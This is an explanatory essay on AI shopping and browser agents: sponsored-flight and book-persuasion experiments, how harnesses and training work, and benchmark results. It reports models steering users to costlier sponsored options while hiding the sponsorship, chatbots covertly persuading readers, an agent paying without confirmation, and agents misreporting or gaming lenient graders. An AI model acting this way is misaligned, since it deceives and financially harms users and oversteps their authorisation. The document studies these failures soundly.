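*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models favour a sponsor when their operator wants them to. The study gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant. The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions and is not normally visible to users, encouraged the assistant to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. The assistant had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the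 time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 per cent of users who appeared well off and 49 per cent of those who appeared disadvantaged. In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and most models frequently brought up the sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned the alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time.

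To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, $c_s$ is that flight's price, $c_n$ is the price of the other flight, $w$ is the user's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. A high $\alpha$ means the model tends to favour the sponsor whatever the amounts. A high $\beta$ means it favours the sponsor less when the extra cost is large for that user, and a high $\gamma$ means it favours the sponsor more when the company earns more. Most models had a moderate or high $\alpha$ and responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. This suggests they were mainly following the operator's hint rather than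 working out how to maximise its profit.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blog post, makes the related objection that the experiment shows only that language models follow instructions, not that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users. That is right about the products, but an agent that follows instructions could still steer its users, because the operator writes the system prompt and the user may never learn what it contains. The post also suggests that a wealthier traveller might reasonably pay more for a better airline. But Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so airline quality cannot explain the overall preference for sponsored flights.

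When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, however, usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 per cent of the time. Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI, and tested what happened when the user asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. With this request, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent for the open models, and from 53 per cent to zero for OpenAI's.

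Such rates depend on how researchers measure them. Maier and colleagues first measured a rate of only 4.7 per cent, because the model grading the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research of this kind uses prompts written by researchers and connects directly to the models instead of testing the products that consumers use.

Salvi and colleagues tested the effect on people by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

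| How participants chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot had little effect by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. The labels did not reduce that effect by a statistically significant amount. Participants who had talked to the covert chatbot rarely identified the books it had promoted.

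It is less clear how much this harmed the participants. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they should have been about as good as the rest. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in exchange for the book, people in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as the others did. In the flight experiment, the cost to the user is obvious, but no real traveller decided whether to take the advice. The software did not complete a purchase in either experiment, whereas an agent with permission to buy could do so without having to persuade anyone.

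### Whether agents serve users better than feeds

The argument for agents is that users can tell an agent what they want. The user of a feed can only click, scroll or leave, and the platform interprets these actions according to its own goal. An agent can check a flight against a stated budget, and the user can check the result. The agent's maker also gains little from keeping the user online after the booking, unless the maker sells advertising. Salvi and colleagues add that an assistant could help people put vague preferences into words and warn them about misleading claims. Maier and colleagues' results also support the argument, since a single request from the user almost eliminated the sponsored recommendations.

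Sun expects agents to help people, particularly against platforms. Shops use visual design and artificial scarcity, such as time-limited offers, to increase sales. These tactics should have less effect on an agent that receives product data directly and compares several shops, although sellers and page layouts can sway agents in other ways. But Sun considers only agents that are loyal to their users, and leaves open whether companies will offer them.

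Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that agents will pursue their users' goals without legal pressure. They argue that companies with their own commercial interests design and run most agents, so the conflict between users and platforms has become one between users and the makers of their agents. Suppose an agent's maker earns a 10 per cent commission on a sponsored flight that costs $1,350, and nothing on an equivalent one that costs $600. Choosing the sponsored flight would earn the maker $135 and cost the traveller an extra $750. A company whose feed earns money from viewing time has no comparable stake in a single purchase, but it has a reason to keep the user watching longer.

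The conflict may also be harder to notice with an agent. Someone reading a ranked list can see at least some of the alternatives, but someone who has delegated a purchase may see only the receipt. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore consider disclosure insufficient and propose a duty of loyalty, which would require the companies behind an agent to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. The weak effect of labels in Salvi and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the view that disclosure is insufficient.

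Subscriptions would reduce the conflict if they replaced commissions and advertising, but a company can collect all three. *Monetizing Intelligence* points out that a company with both free and paid plans must decide how capable to make the version with ads and how much to charge people to avoid them. If the free version is good enough, fewer people have a reason to pay.

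## How an agent turns an instruction into clicks and keystrokes

A language model produces text, so it cannot click a button by itself. A separate program, the harness, shows the model the page and carries out the actions the model names. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the harness attaches an identifier to each element of the page, the model replies with something like `click [1582]`, and the harness performs the click. The harness can be built into the browser, as in Perplexity's Comet, or it can control an ordinary browser from outside.

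The process is a loop. The harness sends the model the user's instruction, the current page and a record of earlier steps. The model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out and returns either the new page or an error message. The loop repeats until the model decides that the task is finished or that it needs to ask the user something.

Agents differ in how much they plan. *A Survey of WebAgents* (Ning, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes some that divide the instruction into subtasks before acting and others that choose one action after another. ScreenAgent makes a plan, then reviews its progress and decides whether to continue, retry or change the plan. WebDreamer predicts in words what each possible action would lead to before choosing one. This is most useful when a click would be hard to undo.

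### Buying a pair of earbuds

Suppose a user types "buy wireless earbuds under $250 that work with my iPhone". The table shows how an agent might handle this at an invented store. The numbers are the harness's labels for page elements, and the commands resemble those that *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) lists for an agent in everyday use.

| Step | What the model receives | Action | What it has to guess |
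|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instruction and an empty tab | Open an electronics store | Which store the user prefers |
| 2 | Home page with a search box, 4 | `type(4, "wireless earbuds")` and press Enter | |
| 3 | 50 products and a maximum-price box, 21 | `type(21, "250")` and press Enter | Whether the limit includes tax |
| 4 | 38 products, the first three at $249, $179 and $129 | `click(33)`, the $179 pair | How many products to compare, and whether cheaper is better |
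| 5 | Product page: Bluetooth, noise cancelling, black or white | Go back and open the $129 pair | What "work with my iPhone" means |
| 6 | Product page: Bluetooth, no noise cancelling | Return to the $179 pair | Whether noise cancelling is worth $50 |
| 7 | The $179 pair, with black already selected | `click(58)`, "Add to cart" | Which colour the user wants |
| 8 | An error, "Element not clickable", and a newsletter pop-up | Close the pop-up and click "Add to cart" again | |
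| 9 | Cart with the earbuds and a $29 protection plan | Remove the plan | Whether the user wants the plan |
| 10 | Checkout page: $193.32 with tax, saved address and card | Ask the user to approve | Whether the address is current |
| 11 | The user's approval | `click(112)`, "Place order" | |
| 12 | A page with an order number | Stop and report the purchase | |

Both conditions in the request are ambiguous. The $249 pair is within the limit at its listed price, but would cost $268.92 at checkout with 8 per cent sales tax. Almost all Bluetooth earbuds can play sound from an iPhone, so the iPhone condition rules out very little if the agent takes it literally. But the user may have meant earbuds that pair automatically or come with an iPhone app.

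By the time the agent asks for approval, it has made most of its guesses. The user sees a black pair for $193.32, but not the $129 pair or the 36 products the agent never opened. Asking at step 5 whether noise cancelling matters would give the user more influence over the choice than asking at step 10 whether to pay.

An agent may also fail to ask for confirmation at all. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers set up a fake Walmart site and gave Comet the task of ordering an Apple Watch there. On some attempts, the agent entered the user's stored card and address and paid without seeking confirmation. A developer can prevent this by making the harness block every payment until the user approves it, whatever the model writes.

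### The formal model

Researchers often describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing the whole situation. The version in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) has seven parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the earbuds purchase |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | The possible states of the browser and the website | What is in the cart, how many pairs are in stock, whether the store has received the order |
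| $\mathcal{A}$ | The actions available to the agent | Clicking, typing, scrolling, stopping |
| $\Omega$ | The observations the agent can receive | The text of a page or a screenshot, with the instruction |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | The probability of each next state after an action | "Add to cart" usually works, but another customer may have bought the last pair |
| $\mathcal{O}$ | The probability of each observation in a given state | The page may show "In stock" without giving the number left |
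| $R$ | The reward | 1 for a correct order and 0 otherwise |
| $H$ | The maximum number of steps | 30, for example |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the website reached that state. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) simplifies the model further by assuming that each action has one fixed result, which is reasonable for a controlled test site but less so for a live store.

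The process is partially observable because the page shows only part of the state. *Beyond Domains* (2026) points to information hidden in the browser and on the website's servers, and to pages that update late. Suppose the agent clicks "Place order" and the page freezes. The page looks the same whether or not the store received the order, so clicking again could place a second order. The agent would do better to check the order history before trying again.

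Because the state is hidden, the agent chooses its action from the history of what it has observed and done. *Beyond Domains* expresses this as a rule that gives each possible action $a$ a probability at step $t$. In simplified notation:

$$P(a_t = a) = \pi_\theta(a \mid q, h_t, o_t)$$

Here $q$ is the instruction, $h_t$ is the history of earlier observations and actions, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with learned parameters $\theta$. The model draws its next action according to these probabilities, so the same request can lead to different earbuds even if the store has not changed.

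The aim is to make the expected total reward as large as possible. In *TimeWarp* (2026), the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it arrives only at the final step. The expected total is then the probability of success:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_t\right] = 1 \times P(\text{success}) + 0 \times P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{success})$$

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning maximises a similar sum, but it can receive reward for every click or minute of viewing. An agent with the reward above gets no more reward for finding better earbuds once it has found a pair that passes the test.

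This reward of 1 or 0 exists only in training and testing, so in a real store the model has to infer from the page whether it has finished. Developers add other ways to end a run in case the model is wrong. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), a run also ends after execution errors, too many repeated actions or a maximum number of steps.

### Reading the page as text or as a picture

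A harness can give the model the page's underlying code, but this is often very long. In Vardanyan's example, a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", takes more than 100 lines of HTML, the language developers use to write web pages. Many harnesses therefore use the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers and other assistive software. The tree describes the same field in a few lines and leaves out the decoration. The harness numbers the text box 39, and the model can fill it in by using that number.

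The accessibility tree's usefulness depends on the website's labels. If a developer has not labelled the button that opens a calendar, the model may not be able to tell what it does. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw much of their content as an image, so the cells and shapes do not appear in the tree as separate elements. The tree also may not show that a pop-up covers part of the page, as in step 8 of the earbuds purchase. Iqbal points out that the model often can't reliably tell from the text whether something is a third party's advertisement or the store's own content.

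The numbers can also go out of date. In one of Vardanyan's examples, element 10 is a "Cancel" button when the model reads the page but becomes "Delete" when the page changes. His harness therefore attaches a version number to each reference and does not act if the page has changed since the model last read it.

A model working from a screenshot gives the coordinates of the point to click. It can see pictures, layout and overlapping windows, and the same method works in programs other than a browser. But an ordinary screenshot shows only the visible part of the page, and small targets are hard to hit. The days in a typical online calendar are about 24 pixels wide, so a click more than 12 pixels to the side of a day's center lands on a neighboring day. When Vardanyan tested OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025, its agent frequently failed to select the right day and sometimes spent several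 minutes trying.

Some harnesses combine the two methods by drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot. In *LoWAgent* (2026), a test for web agents, the numbers on the screenshot match those in the text, so the model can use either to identify a link. This works well on simple pages, but the labels overlap and cover the dates on a calendar with dozens of small boxes.

Vardanyan recommends using the accessibility tree by default and taking a screenshot when the text is insufficient. He founded a company that makes a browser agent with this design. His tests date from 2025, so newer models may well be better at clicking small targets. His criticism of text is likely to hold for longer, because a better model still cannot read a label that the developer never wrote. Text also makes rules easier to enforce, because the harness can check whether a button's label contains "delete" before allowing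 a click, whereas it cannot tell from coordinates alone what the model is about to press.

The choice of actions also affects how quickly an agent works. *OpenWebRL* (2026) gives its agent 13 basic actions, including mouse and keyboard control and switching tabs. *LoWAgent* allows one action at a time but counts filling in and submitting a whole form as one action. When Vardanyan compared the two approaches on a form with 28 fields, filling in one field at a time took 38 calls to the harness and 245 seconds, while filling in several at once took 10 calls and 105 seconds. However, when the agent fills in several fields at once, the model does not see how the page responds until the whole group is finished. On a checkout page, for example, changing the country may change the delivery options further down.

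### What the agent remembers

A model has no record of earlier steps unless the harness supplies one. Costs rise quickly if the harness sends every page visited so far. If each page takes 10,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), a task with 20 actions accumulates 200,000. Old pages can also make it harder for the model to find the relevant information.

*TimeWarp* keeps the latest page and the model's earlier responses, but not the earlier pages. In Vardanyan's harness, the model writes a short note with each action, for example to record the order number on a confirmation page. After 15 actions, this approach used about 12,600 tokens, compared with more than 43,000 for the full history.

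The model loses any information it leaves out of its notes unless it returns to the page. After step 5 of the earbuds purchase, it might note the price and the noise cancelling but not the store's return policy, so it could not use the policy to compare the two pairs.

Long pages cause a similar problem. Vardanyan uses a smaller, cheaper model to remove material that seems irrelevant before the main model reads the page, which cut the cost of a long task by 57 per cent. The smaller model is instructed to shorten repetitive lists to the first five items, so the main model might initially read only five of 50 products. The main model can request the rest, but if it doesn't, the store's ranking determines which earbuds it considers. An agent can therefore depend on a recommender even if its developers never intended it to.

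Some agents also retain information from one task to the next. Ning and colleagues describe Agent S, which stores summaries of successful and failed attempts and retrieves them when it is given a similar task. A personal agent can also store facts about its user, which would help with some of the guesses in the earbuds purchase. For instance, it might store the fact that the user always buys white electronics, though this would be misleading if the earbuds were a present for someone else.

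### Training by imitation

Developers can build an agent from a general-purpose language model by giving it instructions and tools, without training it further. But these models can misread interfaces by focusing on decorative icons instead of controls. Some developers therefore first train the model on screenshots paired with descriptions and coordinates, to teach it to locate elements such as a search box. They then train it on complete tasks, often by imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

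In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. *UI-Mate* (2026) divides each recording into individual decisions. For each one, the model receives the instruction $x$, the history $h_t$ and the current screenshot $o_t$, and learns to produce the recorded response $y_t$, which contains some reasoning and the next action. In simplified form, training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, h_t, o_t)$$

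The loss is small when the model gives the recorded response a high probability. A probability of 0.8 adds about 0.22 to the loss, while 0.1 adds about 2.30.

People have recorded demonstrations on real websites for collections such as Mind2Web, but this is slow and expensive. *Fara-1.5* (2026) therefore uses existing models, including GPT-5.4, to generate demonstrations. Another model plays the user so that the recordings can include conversations, and automated tests check whether each attempt succeeded. The Fara-1.5 model learned from these demonstrations without reinforcement learning, so developers do not always need both training methods.

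The main weakness of imitation is that small errors accumulate, as *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) explains. Suppose an agent chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and it cannot recover from any of them. It would complete a 20-step task only about 67 per cent of the time ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). Real agents can often recover, but they need practice, and a flawless demonstration does not show them what to do after opening the wrong page.

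### Practice on tasks with checkable results

In the reinforcement learning stage, the agent attempts tasks itself and receives a reward based on the result. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. *CUA-Master* (2026) applies this stage to a model already trained on successful recordings, because further imitation was no longer improving it much.

The difficulty is telling reliably whether an attempt succeeded. *CUA-Gym* (2026) uses AI agents to build tasks that a program can check. One agent creates the starting state and the correct final state, and a second writes the test from the task description alone. They revise their work until the test can distinguish the two states. In a mock store, for example, an account might start with no orders and need to end with one order for earbuds under $250. The collection has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, including imitation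 websites where an agent can practise without making real purchases.

Many tasks on real websites have no such test, so developers use another language model as the judge. *Weblica* (2026) gives GPT-4o the task, the agent's actions and the resulting screenshots, and asks whether the agent succeeded. The judge agreed with human evaluators 88 per cent of the time. The judge's mistakes can affect both stages of training, because *Weblica* also uses it to choose which recordings the agent should imitate. In *OpenWebRL*, an attempt receives a reward of 1 only if the judge approves it and the agent formatted its actions correctly.

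Neither method gives the agent much practice in satisfying a particular person. A program can check that the earbuds cost less than $250, and a judge can check that the product page mentions iPhones. But neither check shows whether the buyer would rather have given up noise cancelling and saved $50, unless the task states this. This training should therefore improve an agent's ability to complete a purchase more than its ability to choose what to buy.

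### From World of Bits to Muse and Dots

Much of this method is older than today's language models. World of Bits, a research platform that Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues introduced in 2017, gave agents the pixels and structure of a web page and let them control a mouse and keyboard. The researchers trained agents with human demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Many of the tasks were tiny, such as clicking a particular button, and the agents had little of the general knowledge that would have helped with an unfamiliar request.

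Language models supplied that knowledge. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, the method of alternating reasoning with actions. In one test, the model shopped in a simulated online store, using an example in its instructions and no additional training for the task.

Anthropic brought this approach to a commercial model in October 2024 with computer use, which gave its Claude models tools for controlling a desktop and a browser. Anthropic aimed it at developers, who had to build their own products around it. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, gave subscribers a ready-made agent with its own browser, which ran on OpenAI's computers. Users could watch it work and take over to enter a password or payment details. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent combined Operator's ability to use websites with ChatGPT's research tools. Yang and colleagues give the example of planning a Japanese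 breakfast and buying the ingredients, which requires both abilities.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, each user's agent has its own computer in the cloud, where it can keep working after the user closes the app. It remembers preferences from earlier conversations and asks before making a purchase or sending an email. Muse can use passwords without seeing them, and a separate agent called Sentinel checks everything it sends to the internet. Meta's own description explains how it designed Muse but is weak evidence of how reliably the protections work.

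OpenAI announced its Dots later that month. Each has its own cloud computer and runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Dots reached the cheaper Plus subscription on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published at the time, says Dots find ways to help before the user asks. A dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the store's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves.

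Muse can also make suggestions without an instruction, in which case it has to predict what the user would want done. Recommenders make the same kind of prediction, but Muse can also carry out what it suggests.

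## How often agents finish the task correctly

Researchers usually test a recommender on records of what people did. They hide an item that a shopper went on to buy, have the system rank the catalogue, and check how high the hidden item comes. A common measure, discounted cumulative gain, adds up the relevance of the items on the list and gives less credit for those further down:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

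Here $\text{rel}_i$ is the relevance of the item in position $i$, and $k$ is the length of the list. If only the hidden item is relevant, the score is 1 when that item is in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.33 in seventh.

A recommender can get partial credit for ranking the right item third, but a purchase is either right or wrong. To test an agent that buys earbuds, researchers can check the store's records afterwards for a single order of a suitable pair, sent to the right address. The agent fails if it orders the wrong pair or places the correct order twice. The agent's own report is not enough, because it may describe a purchase that never went through. Old browsing records are also of little use, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Some earlier tests compared an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration, but this penalised agents that reached the right result in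 a different way.

### How errors accumulate

If errors are independent and the agent cannot repair them, as in the earlier 20-step example, an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ finishes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

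On a short task, users would barely notice whether an agent gets 99 or 99.9 per cent of its steps right, but on a long task only the higher rate makes the agent useful.

The formula breaks down once the agent can notice and undo mistakes. If it repairs a share $r$ of them, the chance of success becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \left[1 - (1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task about 61 per cent of the time. If it also repairs four in five of its mistakes, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Without repairs, it would need to get 99.8 per cent of its steps right to do as well.

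Some mistakes are harder to repair than others. An agent that opens the wrong product page can go back, but it may not be able to cancel an order that the store has already shipped. It may also fail to notice that it misunderstood the task. If it has misread the price limit as $350, it will check the cart against $350 and find nothing wrong.

Errors are not really independent either. If an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98 per cent of steps right on the other half, it still averages 99 per cent reliability per step. But it finishes 68 per cent of 50-step tasks, because its mistakes are all concentrated in half of them.

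### WebArena and OSWorld

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software developers and a system for managing a shop's content. They filled the sites with data from real ones and added tools such as a map and a calculator. Because they hosted everything themselves, they could reset the sites to the same starting state before each attempt.

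The 812 tasks come from 241 templates. How they are graded depends on the task. If the agent has to name the customer with the most cancellations, its answer must match the stored name exactly. Some answers only have to contain certain words, and GPT-4 judges whether others mean the same as a reference answer. When a task involves changing something on a site, a program checks the result. For example, one task is to ask on the forum whether a visitor needs a car in New York. The program finds the latest post and checks that it is in the New York section and contains "a car in NYC". A few tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not publish, and the agent passes by reporting that they can't be done.

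The best agent at launch used GPT-4 and completed 14.41 per cent of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students attempted a sample of 170 and completed 78.24 per cent. GPT-4 scored only 11.70 per cent when instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible, because it wrongly judged more than half of the feasible tasks impossible. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models were also poor at exploring and at recovering from failures.

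*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to a whole computer. Agents used a mouse and keyboard to operate real programs, including a browser, a spreadsheet and an e-mail client. Each of the 369 tasks starts from a prepared state, such as an open file, and ends with a script that checks the result. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks whether any remain in the browser's data. The best model completed 12.24 per cent of the tasks. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36 per cent.

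### Scores in 2026

By June 2026, the best models had passed the students' score. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, developers reported scores of 85.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 78.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (R&D World, 2026). The students took the original version, so the comparison is loose, but the models improved far too much in two years for revisions to the test to explain it.

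The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced them with 108 tasks that take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the correct amount among several receipts, tracing the order through e-mail and bank records, and asking the user about an inconsistency. A new e-mail changes the task while the agent is working. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified but completed 20.6 per cent of the new tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed about 13 per cent.

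The simple formula for accumulating errors comes surprisingly close to predicting this drop. A success rate of 83.5 per cent on tasks of about 30 steps implies a reliability of 99.4 per cent per step. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take about 250 to 318 steps on average, depending on the model and settings, so the formula predicts a success rate of 15 to 22 per cent. The match may be partly luck, because the new tasks differ in kind as well as in length. The main problems were that agents forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check, rather than that they clicked the wrong thing. They used less than 7 per cent of their budget to find and repair their own errors.

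*OSWorld 2.0* also awards partial credit, using an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8 per cent of the available credit, which works out at about 43 per cent on the tasks it did not complete. Partial completion may be useful when a person can finish the work, as with an expense claim, but a shopper gains little if the agent stops before placing the order.

Later models have done better. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7 per cent of the tasks and earned 77.9 per cent of the partial credit (Zeeb, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*). The test's creators had revised the tasks in August, so this score does not show that performance had doubled since Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5, which was three months older, completed 36.1 per cent of the revised tasks. Anthropic counted a task as failed whenever the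 model's safeguards intervened, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

### Weaknesses of the tests

Lenient grading can make agents look better than they are. In WebArena, some answers pass if they contain the right words, so an agent asked for one customer's e-mail address could pass by listing every customer's. OSWorld includes 30 impossible tasks, and a program that declared every task impossible would have scored 8.1 per cent, more than any model outside the GPT-4 family achieved at launch.

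Language models that act as judges also make errors. The judge in *Weblica* disagreed with human evaluators 12 per cent of the time. If a judge misclassified 12 per cent of failures and 12 per cent of successes, an agent that completed 10 per cent of its tasks would appear to complete about 20 per cent, and one that completed 90 per cent would appear to complete about 80 per cent.

*OSWorld 2.0* tested each task with two people, then with several strong agents, and checked for ways to earn credit without doing the work. For a task that asked for the shortest walking route, a grader that checked only the places along the way would also have accepted a driving route. The paper also checked for graders that rejected correct results because of harmless formatting. Language models decide only 11.53 per cent of the total score.

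Some tasks may be faulty. *WebATLAS* (2025) describes many of WebArena's original tasks as impossible, noting that students completed only 78 per cent, and uses a checked subset of 165 tasks instead. But the students' score is weak evidence of faulty tasks, because half of their failures came from misreading the request or doing only part of the task. When Xie and colleagues gave 100 WebArena tasks to other students, they completed 88 per cent.

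An easy test can also hide a lack of progress. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared the scores developers had reported on WebVoyager, an older test, with human-graded results on 300 new tasks across 136 live websites. Success rates were much lower on the new tasks. Many of the recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Anthropic's computer-use agent and OpenAI's Operator were the exceptions.

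The new test, Online-Mind2Web, also addresses the criticism that copied websites are too predictable, because it uses live sites. WebArena's copies have no CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and no unexpected redesigns. *OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 copied sites to avoid both. Agents may face both on live sites, but if a site changes between two agents' attempts, researchers cannot be sure that the agents faced the same test. A failure on a live site may also mean that the site blocked the agent, which a more capable model would not necessarily prevent.

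Scores also depend on the harness. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0 per cent of the Online-Mind2Web tasks with the Browser-Use harness, for $1,577. With SeeAct, it completed 36.7 per cent for $246. GPT-5 came first with 42.3 per cent, also using SeeAct, for $171. It completed only about seven more of the 300 tasks than the best Claude result, too few to show that it was the better model. These scores are more than a year old, so they are better evidence about harnesses than about what current agents can do.

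A single success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. One agent might always complete the same 80 tasks out of 100, while another completes each task four times in five. Both would score 80 per cent, but users could learn which tasks to give the first agent and would have to check everything the second did. WebArena gave an early sign of this problem. GPT-4 completed every version of the task for only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined for consistency.

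### Visa's shopping test

Visa (2026) tested consistency directly in a benchmark released on 5 November 2026. Each of 22 AI models from 12 developers attempted 15 shopping scenarios three times, for a total of 990 runs. The scenarios included tasks such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance.

Roberts (2026) explains in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that the customer was also an AI agent. It had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them. In one scenario, the customer asks for help choosing a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended. The model has to find out the customer's budget and other needs, such as support for games and a particular video format.

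To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, which was to buy nothing if no product met them all. A model that bought a suitable television without asking enough questions failed, because Visa wanted to rule out lucky guesses.

In Visa's test, the models passed 57.2 per cent of the runs. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes this figure as the share of trips by "personal AI agents" that led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Visa's measure differs slightly, because a model could pass by buying nothing or fail after choosing a suitable product. Visa also describes its subjects as models rather than the finished agents that consumers use.

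About 54 per cent of the failed runs, or roughly 23 per cent of all runs, ended in a purchase. In some of these, the product did not meet the requirements the model had identified, and in others the model had not found out everything the customer needed. The remaining failures ended without a purchase, which would usually cost a real customer less than buying the wrong laptop.

Models succeeded on 57.2 per cent of individual attempts, but on all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2 per cent of the time. That figure would have been about 19 per cent if the attempts had been independent, and 57.2 per cent if models had always repeated their first result. The models were therefore more consistent than chance, partly because some models were better than others and some scenarios were probably easier, but passing one attempt did not guarantee passing the next.

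Roberts reports that one model from Google and one from Meta tied for first place, each passing 82.2 per cent of its runs. A Claude model came third with 76 per cent, and the lowest score was 28.9 per cent. Each model had 45 runs, so third place was only three passes behind first. At a success rate of 82.2 per cent, a user who made ten independent purchases would have about a 14 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

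Asking good questions seems to have helped models pass. The five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2 per cent of their runs, compared with 44.4 per cent for the five that uncovered the fewest. Some of this gap is due to the rules, because a model could not pass without uncovering every need. The five most expensive models passed 67.1 per cent of their runs, and the five cheapest passed 50.2 per cent.

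Visa has a commercial interest in the results because it sells payment services for AI agents. In 2025 it predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. The low pass rate does not support that forecast, but it does support Visa's argument that agent shopping needs more trust, which Visa's services are meant to provide. Visa has published a white paper and replays of the attempts, so others can check its grading.

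### Why results in everyday use may differ

Visa's test is closer to ordinary shopping than WebArena or OSWorld, but its customers were simulated, and Visa had not yet tested checkout, payment or placing the order. Those steps can only lower the success rate. If an agent chose correctly 82 per cent of the time and then completed 90 per cent of its checkouts, it would finish about 74 per cent of purchases correctly.

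Simulated customers also have fixed requirements and can state them when asked. A real shopper might not know what HDR10+ is, or might decide halfway through that a smaller television would do. But real shoppers may be satisfied with a product that misses one item on a list. They can reject a bad suggestion before the agent pays, and over time they may delegate only the purchases their agent handles well. Agents could therefore succeed more or less often in everyday use than in the test.

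Training can widen the gap because developers train their agents on imitation websites with automatic graders, much like those in the benchmarks. An agent can learn habits that score well on such tests without becoming equally good at tasks that have no test.

In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' benchmark rankings with their performance on its own office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, which included the top two on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on real tasks. The tasks came from one organisation and did not involve shopping, but the result is a reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof that an agent can do a job unsupervised.

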